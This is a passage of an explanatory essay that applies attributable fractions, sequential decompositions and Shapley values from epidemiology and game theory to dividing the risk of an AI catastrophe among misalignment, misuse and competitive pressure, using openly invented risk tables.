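# Shapley values and sequential decompositions for sharing AI risk among causes

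## Why the effects of removing each cause add up to more than the whole

Risk attribution means dividing the chance of a bad outcome among the factors that contribute to it. Epidemiologists do this when they estimate how much lung cancer comes from smoking. Economists do something similar when they split a country's income inequality among its sources, and game theorists developed much of the mathematics while studying how partners in a joint venture should share their earnings. In principle, the same methods apply to the risk of a catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI), such as human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future.

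People who write about AI risk usually trace it to a handful of causes. AI systems might pursue goals that their designers never intended (misalignment), people might deliberately use AI to do great harm (misuse), and companies or states racing each other might release systems before anyone has made them safe (competitive pressure). When causes interact, the facts alone don't determine how to divide the total risk among them into shares such as 50%, 20% and 30%. If we measure how far the risk drops when each cause is removed on its own, the drops often add up to considerably more than the original risk.

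### Why people ask for shares

The wish for shares comes mostly from having limited money and staff. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, cite the advice of the ISO 31000 risk-management standard to allocate mitigation effort in proportion to expected harm. They put 24 AI risks to 272 experts by the Delphi method, a series of anonymous rounds in which panellists read each other's reasons and may revise their answers. If organisations and governments carry on as usual, the panel's mean probability of catastrophic harm by late 2030 is 21.5% from dangerous AI capabilities and 16.6% from competitive dynamics. (The bar for "catastrophic" is far below extinction: more than a million deaths, for example, or more than $100 billion in losses.)

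Those two figures are probabilities of overlapping events, not shares of a total. The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks a probability above 10%, so the probabilities sum to more than 180%. An AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon plausibly belongs under both weapons and dangerous capabilities, as Saeri and colleagues acknowledge. Competitive dynamics overlap with the other risks almost by definition. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the study's website, defines them as competition that raises the risk of developers releasing unsafe systems, and the harm then comes from those systems.

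An earlier poll instead required each respondent's answers to add up to 100%. For *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, 75 researchers supposed that an AI catastrophe had happened and divided the probability among five scenarios and an "other" category. The median answers were between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five scenarios and 20% for "other". The organisers later conceded that the design had problems with mutual exclusivity. A respondent who thinks the most likely catastrophe involves two of the scenarios at once has no suitable category for it.

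AI risk is often hard to attribute to a single cause. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* covers 59 people who attended a summit on existential risk in 2026. One respondent expects competition between companies and countries to lead to superintelligence, and can't see how humans would keep control of it. The risk this person describes needs both competition and loss of control, so it can't be attributed to only one of them.

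### Direct hazards and amplifiers

The effects of removing each cause add up to more than the whole partly because lists of AI risks mix two kinds of cause. A direct hazard, such as a misaligned system that seizes control, can produce the catastrophe itself. An amplifier makes another cause more likely to produce it. Competitive pressure is the standard example, since a race between two companies doesn't cause a catastrophe until one of them builds or releases something dangerous.

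Published taxonomies often list direct hazards alongside the conditions that make them more likely. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) collects several taxonomies, including one that lists malicious use, AI race, organisational risks and rogue AIs. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) acknowledges that many documented risks fit no single category and that systemic pressures can amplify individual failures. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that race dynamics raise the chances of all kinds of risk. If that is right, any share assigned to the race has to come out of the shares for everything else. Misalignment and misuse, the two direct hazards, may not be separate either. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats them as different variables because they call for different interventions, but warns that separating them in the analysis doesn't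 make them independent causes.

The philosopher Toby Ord makes nearly the same distinction between existential risks and what he calls risk factors. In a 2020 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, he guesses that ruling out war between great powers for a century would remove about a tenth of all existential risk. He puts the total risk at one in six, so this would lower it by about one chance in 60, far more than he would assign to asteroids. He also says that such figures overlap and "don't have to add to one".

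The forum post *On the difference between x-risks and x-risk factors* raises the objection that probability theory treats risks and risk factors alike, and that climate change, for instance, could be both. This is correct when calculating the effect of removing a cause. Ord's button could remove a war or an asteroid, and the calculation would be the same. The distinction still helps in interpreting the results, because a pure amplifier has no effect when it is the only cause present but may have a large effect alongside other causes.

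### A risk table for three causes

Nobody has measured how the causes of an AI catastrophe combine, so the following numbers are invented to show the arithmetic. Let M stand for misaligned AI, U for deliberate misuse and R for competitive pressure.

A cause here is anything whose removal would change the risk, including amplifiers. Removing a cause means setting it to a stated reference level, which need not be zero. For R, that level could be the mild rivalry of a well-regulated industry. A risk table lists the risk for every combination of causes present, so it has 2^n entries for n causes, or eight for three causes. The symbol v(S) stands for the entry for the set of causes S.

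| Causes present | Risk of catastrophe, in percentage points (invented) |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| M | 3 |
| U | 1 |
| R | 0 |
| M and U | 4 |
| M and R | 7 |
| U and R | 2 |
| M, U and R | 10 |

The bottom row shows the example's actual world, where the risk is 10%. R alone gives a risk of 0%, as expected of a pure amplifier, but adding R to M raises the risk from 3% to 7%.

The other rows describe hypothetical worlds, so their values depend on how one imagines those worlds. Ferguson, O'Connell and O'Donnell (2020), in *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions*, point out that "removing" a risk factor for disease means imagining a population that never had it, not one that gives it up tomorrow. They also let the remaining factors change in response. A better diet, for example, prevents some strokes directly and others by lowering blood pressure. Read the same way, the entry for M and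 U describes a world that never had strong competitive pressure. Developers in that world may have trained their systems more carefully, and the entry includes any resulting changes in misalignment and misuse.

The attributable fraction of a cause is the proportion by which the total risk falls if one removes that cause alone. If N is the set of all the causes, then for cause i:

attributable fraction of i = [v(N) − v(N without i)] / v(N)

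The definition compares the actual world with one that lacks the cause, which is stricter than comparing people who have a risk factor with people who don't. The looser comparison picks up any difference between the two groups. Ferguson and colleagues remark that it could lead someone to attribute cot deaths to Swiss cheese. The fractions in the invented example are as follows.

| Cause removed | Risk that remains | Fall in risk | Attributable fraction |
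|---|---|---|---|
| M | 2 | 8 | 80% |
| U | 7 | 3 | 30% |
| R | 4 | 6 | 60% |
| Sum of the three | | 17 | 170% |

There were only 10 points of risk to remove, and the three falls come to 17.

The joint attributable fraction of a set of causes is the proportion by which removing the whole set reduces total risk. Without M and R, only misuse remains, with a risk of 1, so their joint attributable fraction is 90%, whereas their separate fractions sum to 140%. For U and R, the joint fraction is 70% and the separate fractions sum to 90%. For all three causes, the joint fraction is 100%, because the example has no risk from other sources. The sum of separate fractions can exceed 100%, but a joint fraction cannot, because removing causes cannot reduce risk below zero.

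### Why this is no error

The example can be treated as a hundred equally likely ways the coming century could go, ten of which end in catastrophe. Misaligned AI (M) alone would cause three of these catastrophes, competitive pressure (R) alone would cause none, and the two together would cause seven, so four of the ten need both. For example, a company short of time might skip the tests that would have exposed a misaligned system. The catastrophe would not have happened if the company had had time to run the tests, or if the system had been aligned. Removing either cause prevents the same four catastrophes, so they are counted in both M's 8 points and R's 6. This double counting accounts for four of the seven surplus points in the sum. The other three arise in the same way, from combinations that include misuse.

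In the standard epidemiological model, a case of disease occurs when a set of component causes is complete. *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) describes every component as a necessary part of its particular mechanism, so the mechanism fails if any one is removed. If a mechanism has two components, its cases therefore count toward two attributable fractions, and if it has three, they count toward three.

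Pearce and Greenland (2023), in *On causal and preventive interdependence*, give an example with smoking and asbestos. Of 1,000 people with both exposures, 35 get lung cancer. With smoking alone, 10 would; with asbestos alone, 5; and with neither, 1. Removing smoking prevents 30 of the 35 cases, or 86%, and removing asbestos prevents 25, or 71% (the manuscript misprints this as 61%). These sum to 157%, although removing both exposures prevents only 34 cases, or 97%. The surplus is the 21 people who get lung cancer only because they have both exposures. Ferguson, Alvarez-Iglesias and colleagues (2016), in *Estimating average attributable fractions with confidence intervals*, also note that separate fractions for the risk factors of a disease often sum to more than one.

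Even so, experts keep producing tables that add up to 100%. Krieger (2017), in *Health Equity and the Fallacy of Treating Causes of Population Health*, counts at least 80 years of refutations of this practice and traces it to the old idea that nature and nurture are shares of a fixed total. Her best-known example is Richard Doll and Richard Peto's 1981 table of the causes of cancer in the United States, which gives 30% for tobacco, 35% for diet and smaller figures for the rest. The best estimates sum to 97%. Doll and Peto knew that causes of cancer interact and said they hoped nobody would add up the column, but people did. When Peto reissued the table in 1985, he gave the total as "200 or more" and explained that the earlier total had been close to 100 by coincidence. Krieger also cites phenylketonuria, which is 100% genetic and 100% environmental because the resulting intellectual disability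 requires both a faulty metabolic gene and a common substance in food.

Interaction can also lower the sum. Suppose two rival AI projects would each cause a catastrophe if the other didn't. Stopping only one prevents nothing, so each has an attributable fraction of zero, while their joint attributable fraction is 100%. The two effects can also cancel out. In an example from Pearce and Greenland, one person falls ill after either of two exposures and another falls ill only after both. If both people receive both exposures, each exposure has an attributable fraction of 50%, and the sum is 100%, as it would be if the exposures didn't interact. This limits what a risk table can show about how causes interact. In the invented example, M gives 3, U gives 1 and the pair gives 4, which fits misalignment and misuse acting separately but would also fit some offsetting mixture of the two patterns. Likewise,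 the story of the four catastrophes that need both M and R is only the simplest explanation of its row.

### What a share might be for

Whether a total of 170% is a problem depends on the purpose of the shares. It is acceptable if the aim is to find out how much of the risk depends on each cause. In the example, eight of the ten points depend on misaligned AI and six depend on competitive pressure. Both claims are true, and they conflict only if one assumes that each point of risk depends on a single cause.

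Someone deciding where to work next also needs other information, chiefly how far a realistic effort would shift each cause and how many people are already trying. The *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* asked about this kind of choice. Of the 59 respondents, 43 wanted more resources for preventing people from using AI to take over, while respondents on average leaned very slightly towards fewer for preventing takeover by misaligned AI. One respondent explained that all the categories were extremely important and that the answers mainly reflected which seemed most neglected, so it would be a mistake to infer that respondents think misalignment is the smaller danger. Commenters also complained that the summit had selected its guests for similar views and that the question was confusingly worded. The organisers of the older scenario poll said that they were asking what might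 go wrong and had not tried to learn which interventions respondents favoured.

Causation is only part of deciding who should pay for prevention or damage. When Saeri and colleagues asked their panel who was responsible for each risk, they separated an actor's obligation to deal with the risk from its capability to do so and from its causal influence. But anyone who wants to divide a bill by causal contribution needs shares that add up to 100%, and attributable fractions of 80%, 30% and 60% add up to 170%. Scaling them down in proportion gives about 47%, 18% and 35%, but these numbers are no longer the effect of removing anything. A sequential decomposition keeps that meaning by removing the causes one after another and crediting each with only the further reduction in risk. The Shapley value averages the results over every possible order.

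## Removing causes one after another: sequential attributable fractions

A health department that plans to eliminate one cause of a disease may want to know how much further the disease would fall if it also eliminated a second. Geir Egil Eide and Olaf Gefeller introduced sequential attributable fractions for such questions in *Sequential and average attributable fractions as aids in the selection of preventive strategies* (1995). Mason and Tu repeat one of Eide and Gefeller's examples, on chronic cough, in *Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects* (2008). Smoking had an attributable fraction of 41.2%, and smoking and dust at work had a joint attributable fraction of 51.2%. If smoking is removed first, it accounts for 41.2% of the cases and dust for a further 10.0%.

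Removing a cause can also mean supplying something people lack. Eide (2008), in *Attributable fractions used for partitioning risk and evaluating disease prevention*, cites an Italian estimate that 15.0% of breast cancer cases might not have occurred if everyone had eaten at least 3,366 micrograms of betacarotene a day. The figure rises to 21.5% if everyone also had at least 8.5 milligrams of vitamin E, so vitamin E accounts for 6.5% of cases when it is added second.

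Ordinary statistical adjustment doesn't make attributable fractions add up to the joint fraction. Mason and Tu describe a study by Coughlin and colleagues of childhood astrocytoma, a brain tumour. Birthweight and the mother's consumption of processed lunch meat had a joint attributable fraction of 79.1%. After adjusting each factor for the other, the researchers still got 55.8% for birthweight and 52.1% for lunch meat, a sum of 107.9%. Adjustment corrects for the two factors tending to occur in the same families, but both fractions still include the cases that removing either factor would prevent.

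### Why every order gives the same total

Let S be the set of causes already gone and j the next one to go. Ferguson and colleagues define the sequential attributable fraction as the further fall in risk from removing j, divided by the original risk. In the notation of the risk table:

sequential attributable fraction of j after S = [v(N without S) − v(N without S and j)] / v(N)

The denominator is always the original risk, even if little of it remains when j is removed. If S is empty, the formula reduces to the ordinary attributable fraction.

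Now remove three causes a, b and c in that order. The three falls in risk are:

- v(N) − v(N without a)
- v(N without a) − v(N without a and b)
- v(N without a and b) − v(N without a, b and c)

When we add the lines, the term subtracted in each one cancels the first term of the next. That leaves v(N) − v(N without a, b and c), and dividing by v(N) gives the joint attributable fraction. The order affects only the terms that cancel, so it can't affect the total. Ferguson and colleagues point out that this follows from the definitions, without any assumption about how the causes work.

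In Pearce and Greenland's figures for smoking and asbestos, removing smoking first gives 86% for smoking and 11% for asbestos, while removing asbestos first gives 26% for smoking and 71% for asbestos. In either order, the two fractions sum to the joint fraction of 97%.

The cancellation works for any numbers, so a correct total is no evidence that the entries in the table are right. Consider 271 lung cancer patients diagnosed in the Haugalandet district of Norway between 1990 and 1996, of whom 70.9% died within a year. A statistical model that gives early diagnosis the same relative effect at every age yields an attributable fraction of 71.2% for late diagnosis. But in these data early diagnosis seemed to help only patients under 75. A model that lets the effect vary with age yields 41.6%, which would mean that eliminating late diagnosis could lower one-year mortality to 41.4%. The sample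 is small and only weakly favours the second model (p = 0.055). If late diagnosis came first in a sequence, the choice of model would change its share by about 30 percentage points and leave a different amount of risk for the causes after it, but the fractions would still add up to the correct total.

### Six orders for one risk table

Three causes can be removed in six different orders. In the invented risk table for misaligned AI (M), misuse (U) and competitive pressure (R), the risk starts at 10 points. If we remove the causes in the order M, U, R, removing M lowers the risk to 2, so M accounts for 8 points. Removing U as well leaves only competitive pressure and lowers the risk to 0, so U accounts for 2. The risk is already 0 when we remove R, so R accounts for 0. The same calculation applies to the other five orders.

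| Order of removal | M | U | R | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M, U, R | 8 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| M, R, U | 8 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| U, M, R | 7 | 3 | 0 | 10 |
| U, R, M | 3 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| R, M, U | 3 | 1 | 6 | 10 |
| R, U, M | 3 | 1 | 6 | 10 |

(All figures are invented, in percentage points of risk.)

Depending on the order of removal, competitive pressure accounts for 0 to 60% of the same risk, misalignment for 30% to 80%, and misuse for 10% to 30%. The ranking also changes, with misalignment having the largest share in three of the orders and competitive pressure in the other three. A campaigner against the race could therefore attribute 60% of the risk to competitive pressure, and a sceptic 0%, without either making an arithmetic mistake.

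The pattern in the table arises because the causes reinforce each other, meaning that each adds at least as much risk when more of the others are present. Misalignment adds 3 points by itself, 3 when misuse is present, 7 when competitive pressure is present and 8 when both are. The cause removed first gets credit for all the risk it adds in combination with the others, and the last only for what it adds alone, which is nothing for a pure amplifier. Removing a cause earlier therefore increases its share or leaves it unchanged.

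The separate attributable fractions that sum to 170% are the shares the causes would have if each were removed first. If each were removed last, the shares would total only 40%, and six of the ten points would belong to no cause.

The rule reverses when causes can substitute for each other. Suppose companies A and B are each building a dangerous system, and the risk is 6 points if both continue, 5 if only A does, 4 if only B does, and 0 if neither does.

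| Order of removal | A | B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| B, then A | 5 | 1 | 6 |

Stopping A first removes little of the risk, because B's system would still cause most of the same catastrophes. The company that stops second gets credit for the risk common to both, so each company's share is larger if it stops last.

A realistic list of causes of AI catastrophe would probably contain both patterns. Two companies might substitute for each other while each reinforces the effect of weak regulation. A company's share would then be largest if it were removed in the middle of the order, after its rival and before weak regulation.

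### When removing one cause changes another

Order also matters because removing one cause can reduce another. In Ferguson and colleagues' example, improving diets first leaves less high blood pressure to treat afterwards. The usual calculations, including those in Ferguson's earlier software, account for the cases that better diets have already prevented but ignore the change in blood pressure.

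Mason and Tu quote Rowe, Powell and Flanders, who objected in 2004 that it is unrealistic to eliminate one risk factor completely while the others stay as common as they were.

Ferguson and colleagues use simulation to deal with this problem. They draw a diagram of which factors influence which others and fit a statistical model to each link. To remove a factor, they set it to its reference level for everyone and simulate new values for everything downstream of it, including the disease. They count the cases, remove the next factor from the simulated population, and repeat. In their data on stroke, the attributable fraction for physical inactivity when it is removed first is larger if the model includes its effects on blood pressure and waist size.

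The mistake could change some of the shares in the AI example. Competitive pressure accounts for 6 points when it is removed first. Suppose 2 of these arise because less hurried developers build fewer misaligned systems, and the other 4 come from other effects, such as catching more misaligned systems before release. An analyst who held the amount of misalignment at its present level would credit competitive pressure with only 4 points. Misalignment, removed next, would get 5 instead of 3, and misuse would still get 1. The total would still be 10, so checking it would not reveal the mistake. Orders that remove misalignment before competitive pressure would give the same shares as before, because no misalignment would be left for competition to affect.

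Epidemiologists can also measure such a pathway separately. O'Connell and Ferguson (2022), in *Pathway-specific population attributable fractions*, leave a risk factor in place and shift only an intermediate factor to the level it would have if the risk factor were absent. They mention the effect of a sedentary life on stroke through blood pressure. The equivalent for AI would be the fall in risk if competition stayed at its current level but misaligned systems became only as common as they would be without competition. Because the causes interact, this fall may not equal the 2 points in the example above.

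### Partitioning along a causal chain

Mason and Tu go further and use the direction of influence to set the order. In their running example, smoking during pregnancy makes low birthweight more common, and both raise the child's risk of mild intellectual disability. They argue that when smoking is responsible for the low birthweight, the resulting harm should be attributed to smoking, so they remove smoking first.

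A worked example uses hypothetical data on 1,250 children exposed to an earlier factor A, of whom 500 also have a later factor B. The first step is to calculate A's ordinary attributable fraction for disability, which is 26.67% and includes any harm A does by making B more common. Children with A are 1.2 times as likely to have B as children without it, so the next step is to divide the 500 by 1.2 to remove A's influence on B. This leaves about 417 children with both factors and moves the other 83 into the group with A only. Each group keeps its original risk of disability, 3% for children with both factors and 2% for those with A alone. In this corrected population, removing B prevents a further 18.33% of the original number of cases. The two fractions sum to 45%, which is the joint attributable fraction.

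That sum works because A and B don't interact in the example. When causes do interact, Eide and Gefeller's method assigns everything that is left to the later cause. Mason and Tu object to this and report the interaction separately. In another of their hypothetical populations, with 42 cases, the two factors together account for 33.33% of the cases and the interaction for 19.05%, or eight cases. The factors partly substitute for each other. Children with both have 12 cases between them, whereas adding up the separate excess risks would predict 20. Removing both factors therefore prevents eight more cases than the total from removing each one alone.

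When causes reinforce each other, the same subtraction gives a negative number. In the three-cause AI example, removing misalignment alone lowers the risk by 8 points, removing competitive pressure alone lowers it by 6, and removing both lowers it by 9. If competitive pressure had no effect on how common misalignment is, the interaction would be −5 points. The items still add up, but a share of −50% is hard to interpret. The method therefore suits substitutes better than the amplifiers that complicate most lists of AI risks.

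### Whether any order is better than the others

All six orders use the same eight entries in the risk table, so someone who knew every entry exactly would still have to choose an order. Any reason to prefer one has to come from outside the table.

A planned programme can provide an order for removing the causes. *Estimating and displaying population attributable fractions using the R package* suggests that sequential fractions may be useful in practice when health authorities introduce interventions one at a time. Suppose that governments planned to end the race by treaty, then solve misalignment, then prevent misuse. In the invented example, the three stages would lower the risk by 6, 3 and 1 points. Each figure is a prediction about what one stage would achieve, and it could turn out to be wrong. The shares are therefore empirical claims, but only about this programme, because governments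 that chose a different order would get different shares of the same risk.

According to Mason and Tu, Eide and Gefeller recommended starting with the factor that has the largest attributable fraction. This is sensible advice for someone who wants quick results, but it can give amplifiers too small a share when used to divide risk among causes. In the AI example, misalignment would go first, with 8 points. If the planners then removed whichever cause lowered the risk most at each step, misuse would follow with 2 points and competitive pressure would get nothing. Yet competitive pressure has a separate attributable fraction of 60%, twice that of misuse.

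AI risk doesn't fit the programme model well because there is no stage at which one cause has been eliminated and work on the next begins. Different organisations work on alignment, misuse and competition at the same time, and most of their efforts would reduce a cause without eliminating it. The useful quantity for choosing among these partial efforts is the marginal effect of each one, starting from the current situation.

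The argument from causal chains looks more promising. Competitive pressure plausibly comes before the other two causes, since companies in a hurry may train systems carelessly and release them without safeguards against misuse. If so, competitive pressure should be removed first. The order of the other two then doesn't matter in the invented table, because misalignment and misuse add to the risk separately once competitive pressure is removed. The shares are 60% for competitive pressure, 30% for misalignment and 10% for misuse.

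But the influence probably runs in both directions. A company that releases a powerful system, aligned or not, puts more pressure on its rivals, and fear of what a hostile state could do with AI is a motive for racing. Ferguson and colleagues' diagrams can't contain loops like this. Dating the causes would break the loop, so that competition this year affects misalignment next year, which affects competition the year after. But that would replace three causes with a long list, and "competition" would appear at several places in the order. The list also has no obvious starting point. Investors' demand for profit comes before competitive pressure, so if we added it as a cause, it would go first and could take much of competition's share.

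Mason and Tu acknowledge that their results depend on the assumed order and that the method can't prove that order correct. Knowing when each cause arose doesn't settle the order either. Their approach removes the earliest cause first and credits it with everything that depends on it, but one could just as reasonably credit each cause with what it added when it arrived. Commercial rivalry existed long before advanced AI. If misuse and then misalignment came later, rivalry added nothing at first, misuse added 2 points and misalignment added 8, the same figures as removing the causes from latest to earliest (M, U, R). Rivalry's share is therefore 60% under Mason and Tu's rule and 0% if each cause is credited with what it added on arrival.

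Courts have to choose between such rules. Eide lists liability law among the uses of attributable fractions, alongside epidemiology and health policy. Under a common legal principle, someone who worsens an existing injury pays only for the added harm, which amounts to crediting causes in the order they arrived. A legislature could apply that principle to AI disasters, or it could make the companies that started a race liable for everything the race made possible. Either law would fix an order, and insurers would know what to charge, at least for disasters with survivors who could make a claim. But the order would rest on a judgment about who ought to pay, and lawmakers could change the shares by amending the law, even if the risk stayed the same.

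Eide and Gefeller also proposed a way to avoid choosing, which is to average each cause's fraction over all the possible orders.

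## Averaging over all removal orders: the Shapley value

In the invented AI example, misalignment (M) accounts for 8, 8, 7, 3, 3 and 3 points of risk in the six removal orders, an average of 5.33. Misuse (U) averages 1.83 points and competitive pressure (R) 2.83. The three averages add up to 10 because the three shares add up to 10 in every order.

Game theorists call these averages Shapley values, after Lloyd Shapley, the American mathematician who introduced them in 1953. Dividing them by the total risk gives what Eide and Gefeller call average attributable fractions: 53% for misalignment, 18% for misuse and 28% for competitive pressure. (Rounding accounts for the missing 1%.)

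Removing misalignment lowers the risk by 5.33 points on average if the order is chosen at random, though no single order gives exactly that figure. The average also doesn't show how much a cause's contribution varies between orders. Kargin (2003), in *Uncertainty of the Shapley Value*, proposes measuring this by the variance of the contribution across the orders. The standard deviation is 0.9 points for misuse, 2.4 for misalignment and 2.6 for competitive pressure, whose average contribution is only slightly larger than that.

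### Two ways to write the formula

Shapley's definition adds causes one at a time instead of removing them. For n causes, the formula is:

Shapley value of i = (1/n!) × the sum, over all n! orders, of [v(the causes before i, with i) − v(the causes before i)]

The average is the same whether causes are removed or added. Removing causes in the order M, U, R gives each the same credit as adding them in the order R, U, M, and the full list of orders includes the reverse of every order.

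Three causes have 6 orders, but ten have 3,628,800. Fortunately, many of these orders repeat the same calculation, as Ferguson, Alvarez-Iglesias and colleagues (2016), in *Estimating average attributable fractions with confidence intervals for cohort and case-control studies*, point out. What a cause adds depends on which causes came before it, but not on the order in which they came. Let S be the set of causes before i, and |S| the number of causes in it. Those causes can come in |S|! different orders, and the causes after i can come in (n − |S| − 1)! orders. The product of these two numbers is how often the same term appears in the long sum, which gives a shorter formula:

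Shapley value of i = the sum, over all sets S without i, of [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

With ten causes, this takes 512 terms for each cause. With three, it takes four. The terms for misalignment are as follows.

| Causes already present | Risk that M adds | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| U | 3 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| R | 7 | 1/6 | 1 1/6 |
| U and R | 8 | 1/3 | 2 2/3 |
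| Total | | 1 | 5 1/3 |

(The risks are invented, in percentage points.)

The weights differ because M is equally likely to come first, second or third, so each position gets a third of the weight. If M comes first, no other cause is present, and if it comes third, both are. If it comes second, either U or R comes before it, so these two cases get a sixth each.

A simpler alternative, which Kargin mentions, is to give all four sets the same weight. Game theorists call the result the Banzhaf value. It gives 5.25 points to misalignment, 1.75 to misuse and 2.75 to competitive pressure. These sum to 9.75, so a quarter of a point is not assigned to any cause.

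### The conditions that single out this rule

Averaging over all orders has a stronger justification than compromise between people who prefer different orders. Shapley stated conditions for dividing a total and proved that only this rule meets them all. Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, lists the conditions as efficiency, symmetry, the null player axiom and additivity.

Efficiency here means that the shares must add up exactly to the risk that the causes produce together. If some risk would remain without any of the causes, the shares add up to the total risk minus that remainder.

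Symmetry requires two causes to get equal shares if each adds the same risk as the other, whatever other causes are present. Only the entries in the risk table count, so the shares are equal even if one cause is a crime and the other an accident.

The null player axiom gives a share of zero to a cause that doesn't change the risk in any combination. It doesn't apply to competitive pressure, which adds risk when misalignment is present.

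Additivity is about combining two risk tables. Suppose one table covers catastrophes before 2050 and another covers catastrophes from 2050 onwards. If a catastrophe rules out any later one, no history can contain both kinds, so adding the tables entry by entry gives the risk for the whole period. Additivity requires each cause's share of that risk, in points, to equal the sum of its shares for the two parts.

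Shapley originally listed only three conditions, because his efficiency condition also assigns nothing to irrelevant causes. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Shapley value* sets out this three-condition version.

To see why only one rule can meet the conditions, break the invented 10 points into simpler parts. Misalignment produces 3 points alone, and misuse produces 1. Another 4 points require both misalignment and competitive pressure, 1 requires both misuse and competitive pressure, and the last 1 requires all three causes. Each part is a small risk table of its own. In the 4-point table, misuse never matters, so it gets nothing. The other two causes are interchangeable there, so symmetry gives them equal shares, and exact addition makes those shares 2 points each. The same reasoning leaves no choice in the other tables, and additivity says to sum the results:

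- M: 3 + 2 + 1/3 = 5.33
- U: 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 = 1.83
- R: 2 + 1/2 + 1/3 = 2.83

Any risk table breaks up this way, although some parts are negative when causes substitute for each other. In the earlier example of companies A and B, the parts are 5 points for A alone, 4 for B alone and −3 for the pair. Splitting the −3 equally gives A 3.5 points and B 2.5, the same shares as averaging over the two removal orders.

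If any one of the conditions is dropped, other rules satisfy the rest. Always removing the causes in the order M, U, R violates only symmetry. An equal split of 3.33 points per cause violates only the null player axiom, since it would assign risk even to an irrelevant cause. The Banzhaf value violates only exact addition. Scaling down the separate attributable fractions until they sum to 100%, which gave 47%, 18% and 35%, violates only additivity.

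Shapley's theorem concerns a rule that works for every possible risk table, but someone who has only one table might not care about the others. Neyman showed that the conditions have to hold only for that table, the tables that result from deleting causes from it, and sums and differences of these. The theorem still applies only if its conditions are accepted, and they may or may not suit the causes of a catastrophe.

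### From sharing profits to sharing disease

Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, describes the value as what a player can expect to add to a group that forms at random. In one of his examples, two traders each own a right-hand glove, a third owns a left-hand glove, and a pair sells for a dollar. The owner of the left-hand glove gets about 67 cents and the others get about 17 cents each, even though the group would still earn its dollar if one right-hand owner left. Similarly, a cause of disease could have an attributable fraction of zero but an average attributable fraction of 17%.

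Epidemiologists reached the same calculation from both the theory of profit-sharing and regression analysis. *Estimates of cancer population attributable fractions for multiple risk factors* (Di Maso, 2017) credits Louis Anthony Cox with adapting the theory of profit-sharing to disease. In the adaptation, risk factors replace the players, and the joint risk from a set of factors replaces the amount a group can earn. Di Maso traces Eide and Gefeller's average attributable fraction to William Kruskal, a statistician who averaged over orders to compare the importance of variables in a regression. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Partitioning Attributable Risks in Epidemiology* (Land and Gefeller, 1997) brought in the Shapley value explicitly. *Quantitative Assessment of the Responsibility for the Disease Load in a Population* (Uter and Gefeller, 2005) calls the resulting shares partial attributable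 risks and describes Shapley's conditions as "axioms of fairness".

Kargin reports Land and Gefeller's figures for heart attacks, in which the rate would be 77% lower without smoking and three kinds of abnormal cholesterol. The Shapley values divide this into 40.5% for abnormal LDL cholesterol, 21.1% for smoking, 8.0% for VLDL and 7.4% for HDL. Kargin then computes the spread across orders and concludes that only LDL and smoking have statistically significant effects. The spread doesn't support this conclusion, because it measures disagreement between orders rather than uncertainty about the data. It would stay the same if the researchers knew every entry in the risk table exactly. A large spread means that a cause's share depends heavily on the averaging, but it doesn't show that the effect might be due to chance.

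### Ten risk factors for stroke

Ferguson and colleagues reanalysed data from INTERSTROKE, a study of stroke in 32 countries. They used its data on patients with ischaemic stroke, which results from a blocked blood vessel, and on people without stroke matched to them by age, sex and region. Going through every order of the ten risk factors was impractical, so they drew 10,000 orders at random and simulated the removals in each. They estimated that removing all ten factors would prevent 88.6% of these ischaemic strokes.

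They divided this total twice, first including the effects that risk factors have on each other, such as the effect of inactivity on blood pressure, and then ignoring those effects.

| Risk factor | Average attributable fraction with indirect effects | Without indirect effects |
|---|---|---|
| High blood pressure | 23.0% | 23.8% |
| Physical inactivity | 19.5% | 16.5% |
| Blood lipids | 15.0% | 15.9% |
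| Waist-to-hip ratio | 7.8% | 7.9% |
| Diet | 7.3% | 7.1% |
| Smoking | 6.4% | 7.1% |
| Heart conditions | 4.3% | 4.8% |
| Stress | 2.6% | 2.1% |
| Alcohol | 1.4% | 1.7% |
| Diabetes | 1.4% | 1.8% |

Inactivity changes most, by 3 percentage points, and most of the others change by less than 1. Ferguson and colleagues found larger differences in the sequential fractions. Averaging would shrink these differences for two reasons.

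First, ignoring an indirect effect causes an error only in some orders, so averaging over all orders shrinks the error. For example, once high blood pressure has been removed, inactivity can't act through it, and ignoring that pathway does no harm. In the earlier AI example, an analyst who ignored competition's effect on misalignment gave competitive pressure 4 points instead of 6 when it was removed first. Suppose the same 2 points are missing in every order that removes competitive pressure before misalignment. Those are half the orders, so its Shapley value is only 1 point too low. That error is still large enough to matter, because it lowers competitive pressure to 1.83 points, level with misuse.

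Second, errors for the same factor can have opposite signs. In Ferguson and colleagues' diagram, behaviour affects waist size, and waist size affects diabetes and heart conditions. If the analyst ignores these links, waist size gets too much credit when it is removed after inactivity and too little when it is removed before diabetes. This may be why its average barely changes.

For alcohol, the indirect effects lower the share. In the fitted models, binge drinking directly raises the risk of stroke by 83% and raises the odds of high blood pressure by 65%, but it lowers the odds of the worst lipid levels by 44%. Some of this apparent benefit may be reverse causation. Ferguson and colleagues point out that people may change how much they drink after a diagnosis of heart trouble, which can easily look like a benefit of alcohol in a study that asks patients about their past habits.

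The standard errors of 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points measure only the simulation error from using 10,000 removal orders instead of all 3.6 million, with the data and diagram held fixed. An error in the diagram could change the results by much more, as the 3-point change for inactivity shows.

### Smoking, alcohol and oral cancer

The effect of averaging is easier to see in a study with only two causes. Di Maso compared several methods using Italian study data on 942 patients with oral cavity cancer and 2,490 people without it.

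| Method | Smoking | Alcohol | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
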